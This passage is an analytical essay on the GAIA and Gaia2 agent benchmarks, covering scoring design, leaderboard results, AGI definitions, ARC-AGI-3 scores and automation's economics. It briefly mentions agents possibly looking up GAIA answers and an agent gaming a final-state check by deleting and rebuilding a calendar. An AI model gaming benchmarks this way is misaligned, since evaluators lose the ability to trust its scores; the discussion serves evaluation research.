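Faulty and outdated questions cause the opposite problem, because an agent can lose marks for a correct answer. Mialon and colleagues advised replacing broken questions every year, but there is little sign that anyone has. In 2026 the two sets together still have 146, 245 and 75 questions at the three levels, as in 2023.

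However, decay has done less damage than we might expect. CustomGPT.ai's system matched the official answer on 281 of the 301 test questions, so at most 20 can be impossible to get right. On the validation set, 159 of the 165 questions were each solved in at least one of Kapoor and colleagues' 23 runs, although some agents may have looked up the answers. If a few official answers are wrong, a score of 100% would be suspicious, because an agent that worked out the answers itself would have no way to reproduce the mistakes.

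### Gaia2

GAIA's creators, with Scialom again as last author, replaced the test instead of renewing its questions. *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), Hugging Face's launch post for the successor, explains that GAIA's easiest levels had become too easy and that agents were close to solving the hardest.

In GAIA, the environment changes only when the agent acts, whereas in Gaia2 the clock keeps running while the agent thinks, and new events arrive. Gaia2 simulates the smartphones of fictional users, with email, a calendar, contacts, shopping, files and other apps, which the agent operates through 101 tools. The information on each phone is consistent across apps, so people in the calendar also appear in the contacts. In one of the 1,120 scenarios, the user wants the agent to email some friends about a party, wait for their replies and choose a time that suits everyone. The friends reply at different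 times, so the agent has to notice each reply and wait for them all before booking.

There are seven types of task. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* gives these scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning, averaged over three runs:

| Task type | What it tests | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Gathering facts from several apps | 79.6% |
| Execution | Following instructions with several steps | 69.2% |
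| Ambiguity | Dealing with unclear or conflicting requests | 51.9% |
| Adaptability | Changing course after a new event | 40.4% |
| Noise | Coping with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4% |
| Agent-to-agent | Working through other agents instead of using apps directly | 17.9% |
| Time | Acting at the right moment, such as ordering a cab after three minutes | 0.0% |

GPT-5's average score of 42.1% was the highest of the 16 entries, and *Gaia2* reports it as 42% pass@1. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's overall score fell to 18.2%, but it scored 5.2% on the time tasks.

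When marking a scenario, the software ignores actions that only read information, so the agent can explore freely. It compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email or adding an appointment, with a set of correct actions that people wrote in advance. The agent must perform all the correct actions with the right content, each after any actions it depends on, and within a time window where timing matters. The software checks some details for an exact match and uses a language model to judge others.

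Checking only the final state of the phone would be simpler, but an agent that deleted the user's calendar and then rebuilt it would pass. Comparing actions, however, may fail an agent that finds a good solution the scenario's writers did not foresee.

Gaia2's search tasks were nearly out of date at launch. El Filali and Bedar cite the view of Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and that one which starts at 80% is already dead. GPT-5 scored 79.6% on the search tasks, though the time tasks left plenty of room for improvement. Gaia2 also has no measured human score, unlike GAIA. Hugging Face expects that people could in principle get 100%, but that is an assumption about the benchmark's design.

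The newest entry on Meta's leaderboard dates from September 2025. In October 2026, Feng and colleagues reported 55.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using only the execution, search, adaptability and time tasks. GPT-5 averaged 47.3% on those four types. Feng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of just 32 scenarios per type, which would give their total a margin of error of about nine points, so the overall gain could be luck. The gain on time tasks looks more likely to be real, since their best score was 37.5%, with Gemini 3 Flash, and no system on Meta's leaderboard had reached 10%.

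Their results also suggest that gains on GAIA do not always carry over to other benchmarks. AOrchestra, an older scaffold that creates helper agents as it goes, raised Gemini 3 Flash's GAIA score from 69.1% in a plain loop to 76.4%. On Gaia2, the same scaffold lowered the model's score from 46.9% to 39.8%.

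## Whether solving GAIA would signal general intelligence, and how soon

Mialon and colleagues wanted GAIA to track progress towards general intelligence, which it can do only if agents that are good at its questions are also good at much else. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An AGI must be about as robust as an average person on simple real-world questions.
2. GAIA measures that robustness.
3. So no system that fails GAIA is an AGI, and solving GAIA would be a milestone on the way to one.

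The paper "posits" the first premise without arguing for it, but the premise is hard to reject. We would hardly call a system generally intelligent if it kept failing at tasks most people can do in ten minutes with a browser. The conclusion is also modest, because it makes passing GAIA necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

Elsewhere Mialon and colleagues go further and suggest that a system capable of solving GAIA would "arguably be a competent General AI". For that to be right, systems that fall short of AGI would have to find GAIA very hard to pass. If we assume that every AGI passes, Bayes' rule gives

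$$P(\text{AGI} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{AGI})}{P(\text{AGI}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not AGI})\,(1 - P(\text{AGI}))}$$

Suppose we gave a system a 10% chance of being an AGI before seeing its GAIA score. If one in five systems that aren't AGIs could pass, a pass would raise that chance to 36%. If four in five could, a pass would raise it only to 12%.

In 2023, when the best machine score on GAIA was 15%, it was reasonable to think that few systems short of AGI could solve it. That became much harder to believe after a small team at CustomGPT.ai reached 93% just by building software around other companies' models. Either those models were already AGIs that needed better software, or solving GAIA doesn't require AGI.

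### Two definitions of AGI

The paper refers to two outside definitions. One comes from Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), which treats AGI as a matter of degree. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. The AI can take as long as it likes. Ngo gives examples for each length of time:

| Time for the expert | Examples of tasks |
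|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognising an object, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Looking up a fact, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Negotiating a business deal, reviewing a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Writing a new operating system, making a scientific discovery |

GAIA's questions took people about 7 to 18 minutes on average, depending on the level, so they fall between the one-minute and one-hour rows. Mialon and colleagues say only that a system that solves GAIA "can be assessed in the context of t-AGI". Solving GAIA would not show that a system is a ten-minute AGI, because a ten-minute AGI must be able to do most tasks of that length, and nearly all of GAIA consists of finding facts and combining them.

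The definition also requires a comparison with experts. Ngo thinks this is important because laypeople have little experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at chess or coding doesn't mean much. GAIA's designers deliberately chose questions that need no expertise. The closest equivalent to an expert on these questions would be a professional researcher, who would probably make fewer mistakes than GAIA's annotators did.

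A reader commenting on Ngo's post raised another problem with using time as the measure, arguing that what a person does during a month matters more than the month itself. Designing a new type of lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, involves building up concepts that nobody has written down, while summarising an enormous book does not. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise guess. The same doubt applies to ten-minute tasks, since following links to a known kind of fact is different from working out an unfamiliar game.

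The other definition comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that rates systems on performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" limits the comparison to people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. The Expert and Exceptional levels require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles. In 2023, the framework rated ChatGPT and Llama 2 as "Emerging", one level below Competent.

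The leading GAIA systems may well meet the Competent standard of performance on GAIA itself, but GAIA cannot show that they meet it on most other tasks. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, including understanding a film and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They say that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is one. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, whereas GAIA's questions are fixed. They also expect open-ended tasks to reflect real life better than tasks that are easy to mark, as GAIA's are.

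Morris and colleagues also require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. GAIA requires an answer to every question and gives no credit for knowing when to ask, so an agent that admits it is stuck scores the same as one that makes something up. Scialom has made much the same complaint about other benchmarks. On Latent Space, he described two models that each get 50% of questions right. One answers everything and is wrong half the time, while the other answers only 60% and says "I don't know" to the rest. Scialom prefers the second model, but both would get the same score on GAIA.

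Later attempts to measure AGI have moved further from GAIA's approach. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide intelligence into ten faculties and propose testing each separately. They find large gaps in existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. They also suggest comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, whereas most or all of GAIA's annotators had a degree.

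*A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives a good reason for testing abilities separately: a system can solve a general task by compensating for a weakness. For example, an agent with a poor memory could still do well on GAIA by looking everything up again. When the paper tested ten components of cognition individually, AI systems of the time could do only about half the tests, many of which are simple for people.

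### Easy and hard tasks in 2026

GAIA's creators bet that we would learn more about AI from tasks that are easy for people than from ever-harder exams. AI's progress in 2026 is a good test of that bet because it extended to both the tasks people find easiest and those they find hardest.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as a model that had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, which are among the hardest tasks for people. One was the cycle double cover conjecture from the 1970s, which says that in any network that can't be split by removing a single link, you can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

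GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on a set of simple 2D puzzle games. If difficulty for people were a good guide to difficulty for AI, a model that could solve problems people find hard would find these games trivial. The result supports the first premise of GAIA's argument, because success on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easy ones, so the easy ones need testing too.

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026. Faisal writes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it puts an agent in an interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal, which the agent has to discover by exploring. At the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%. Three months later, CustomGPT.ai's system overtook the human score on GAIA. These were different systems, so the comparison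 is loose, but it suggests that AI could match people on GAIA while failing badly at other things people find easy. That counts heavily against the claim that a system that solves GAIA is a competent general AI.

The failure did not last long. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the model when it could carry forward notes of its choice. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, compared this with the 99.9% it scored in OpenAI's set-up. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100% respectively, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

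| Date | Model | ARC Prize's standard set-up | OpenAI's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the columns makes the early failures harder to interpret. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores by changing two settings. One let the model keep its reasoning from earlier steps, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could continue. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. So the early failures were partly due to the test software discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which doesn't happen to a person playing the same game.

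That is a reason to prefer OpenAI's set-up, but models are easier to compare when they all use the same set-up. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone writes better software for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. GAIA has the same problem, because the choice of scaffold can double or halve a model's score.

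Even a perfect GAIA score would not settle whether a system has general intelligence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) challenged claims by OpenAI's Greg Brockman about the model being AGI. Marcus was impressed that it had beaten human performance on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels, but did not consider this proof of AGI. He expected it to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where its answers could be verified.

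If Marcus is right, how easy a task is for people may have been the wrong property to focus on. Software can check a proof written in a formal language, an ARC-AGI-3 level and a GAIA question, even though the three differ enormously in difficulty for people. Developers can therefore use the result of the check as a reward in training, or have an agent try again until it succeeds. Mialon and colleagues chose short, checkable answers to make GAIA easy to mark, which may also have made it easier for AI to solve. A task such as settling a dispute between two colleagues might be a better test of what is still missing, although it would be much harder to score.

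### Scialom's forecasts and LeCun's doubts

Scialom's forecasts are more cautious than the GAIA paper's suggestion of a competent general AI. In July 2024, he expected "something big" within five years, meaning a breakthrough, not AGI. He denied that deep learning was reaching its limits and expected five to ten more years of gains from existing methods alone. He told Latent Space that AGI "will change the world" and that Meta wanted to work towards it. Leiser spends about four minutes on AGI in the podcast episode *Llama 2, Llama 3, Agents & AGI with Thomas Scialom*, but the show notes give no date for its arrival.

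Scialom's "something big" forecast runs to July 2029 and is too vague to be clearly proved wrong. OpenAI's release of its first reasoning model two months after he made the forecast could count, and so could GPT-5.6 Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. His forecast about existing methods is more informative, because a long stall before 2029 would count against it, though none has happened so far. But it isn't clear whether reasoning models are an existing method, since reinforcement learning was old in 2024 but using it to train models to reason at length was much newer.

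His view of scaling is also hard to refute, because he defines scaling so broadly that it covers almost any technical improvement. He told Latent Space that he didn't know whether scaling was all you need but "will not bet against scaling". He counts better algorithms as scaling because they get the same result from less computing power, and he says the same of storing a model's numbers with fewer bits. He advises startup founders to assume that the next generation of models will be better at everything, and to avoid businesses that exist to patch the current one's weaknesses.

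Ngo's forecasts are easier to check. He guessed, very roughly, that in 2023 AI could do most tasks that take people one second, and that this time would grow tenfold every year and a half. GAIA's Level 3 questions took people 17.7 minutes on average, or about a thousand seconds, and AI would reach that length in late 2027 on his schedule. CustomGPT.ai's system matched people at Level 3 in June 2026, more than a year early, though that doesn't mean AI could do most other 18-minute tasks by then.

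Ngo also gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 AI would beat anyone at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. JoyAgent's score of 67.1% on the GAIA test set in October 2025 gives some reason to doubt that this came true on time. GAIA is more useful for refuting a claim about "any task" than for confirming it, because one clear failure is enough to refute the claim, while even a perfect score would cover only 466 questions.

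Yann LeCun, another GAIA author, doubts that language models lead to AGI. In a Twitter post in February 2023, he called them an "off-ramp" on the highway towards human-level AI. He has worked instead on JEPA, a type of model that learns to predict an abstract description of the missing parts of an input, such as a video, without filling in every pixel.

Scialom disagrees less than this might suggest. He told Latent Space that JEPA has "the same goal" as his work on agents, and called it very fundamental research with some promising early results. He also thought agents would probably have to move in that direction later. The two researchers could support the same benchmark because GAIA tests a whole system, whatever kind of model it uses.

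Systems built on language models have now solved GAIA, which favours Scialom's approach. This result does little to refute LeCun, whose claim was about human-level AI, unless we accept the paper's stronger claim about what solving GAIA would mean. If we do, these systems have met a standard that LeCun endorsed as a co-author of the paper.

When a Latent Space host mentioned existential risk in passing, Scialom gave no view on it and talked about how useful the models were.

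### Who would gain from automation

In the GAIA paper, Mialon and colleagues warn that fully automating more kinds of work could leave most of the gains with the owners of the technology instead of with workers, and they regard this as an argument for open source. They distinguish full automation from partial automation, which still needs a person to step in. In their view, a system with a 1% error rate still needs that person, even though it is almost as accurate as one with no errors. They say that solving GAIA requires full automation because an answer cannot be approximately right.

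The link between GAIA and full automation is weak. CustomGPT.ai's system got about one test question in 15 wrong, and a user wouldn't know which one, so important answers would still need checking. But people also make mistakes on GAIA, and employers routinely let one person do a job without having someone else check everything. A machine can replace a worker if it is cheap enough and makes serious mistakes no more often than the worker does. The concern about who gains could therefore arise well before AI reaches the standard in the paper.

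Open source would help in some ways. If anyone can download a strong model, its developer cannot charge monopoly prices, and small firms can build on it. Free models can also be strong. Faisal reports that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with an open-source system that runs offline.

But people also need the means to run a model. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 405 gigabytes even at one byte each, far more memory than a home computer has. When a Latent Space host raised this, Scialom conceded it was "probably true" that people couldn't use the model at home. He hoped the community would find a way, and said it had got an earlier Llama model running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, within two weeks. If the community didn't find a way, much of the gain would go to data centre owners.

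Smaller models would not solve the whole problem either. Suppose an accountant and her employer can both run the same free model on a laptop. She can use it too, but her employer can now do the accounts with it and no longer needs to pay anyone for the work. She gains from cheaper services but loses her salary, while the firm's owners keep the savings or pass them on to customers. Open source can limit what an AI company earns from its model, but protecting the accountant's income would take something else, such as a share in the firm or a tax on its profits.
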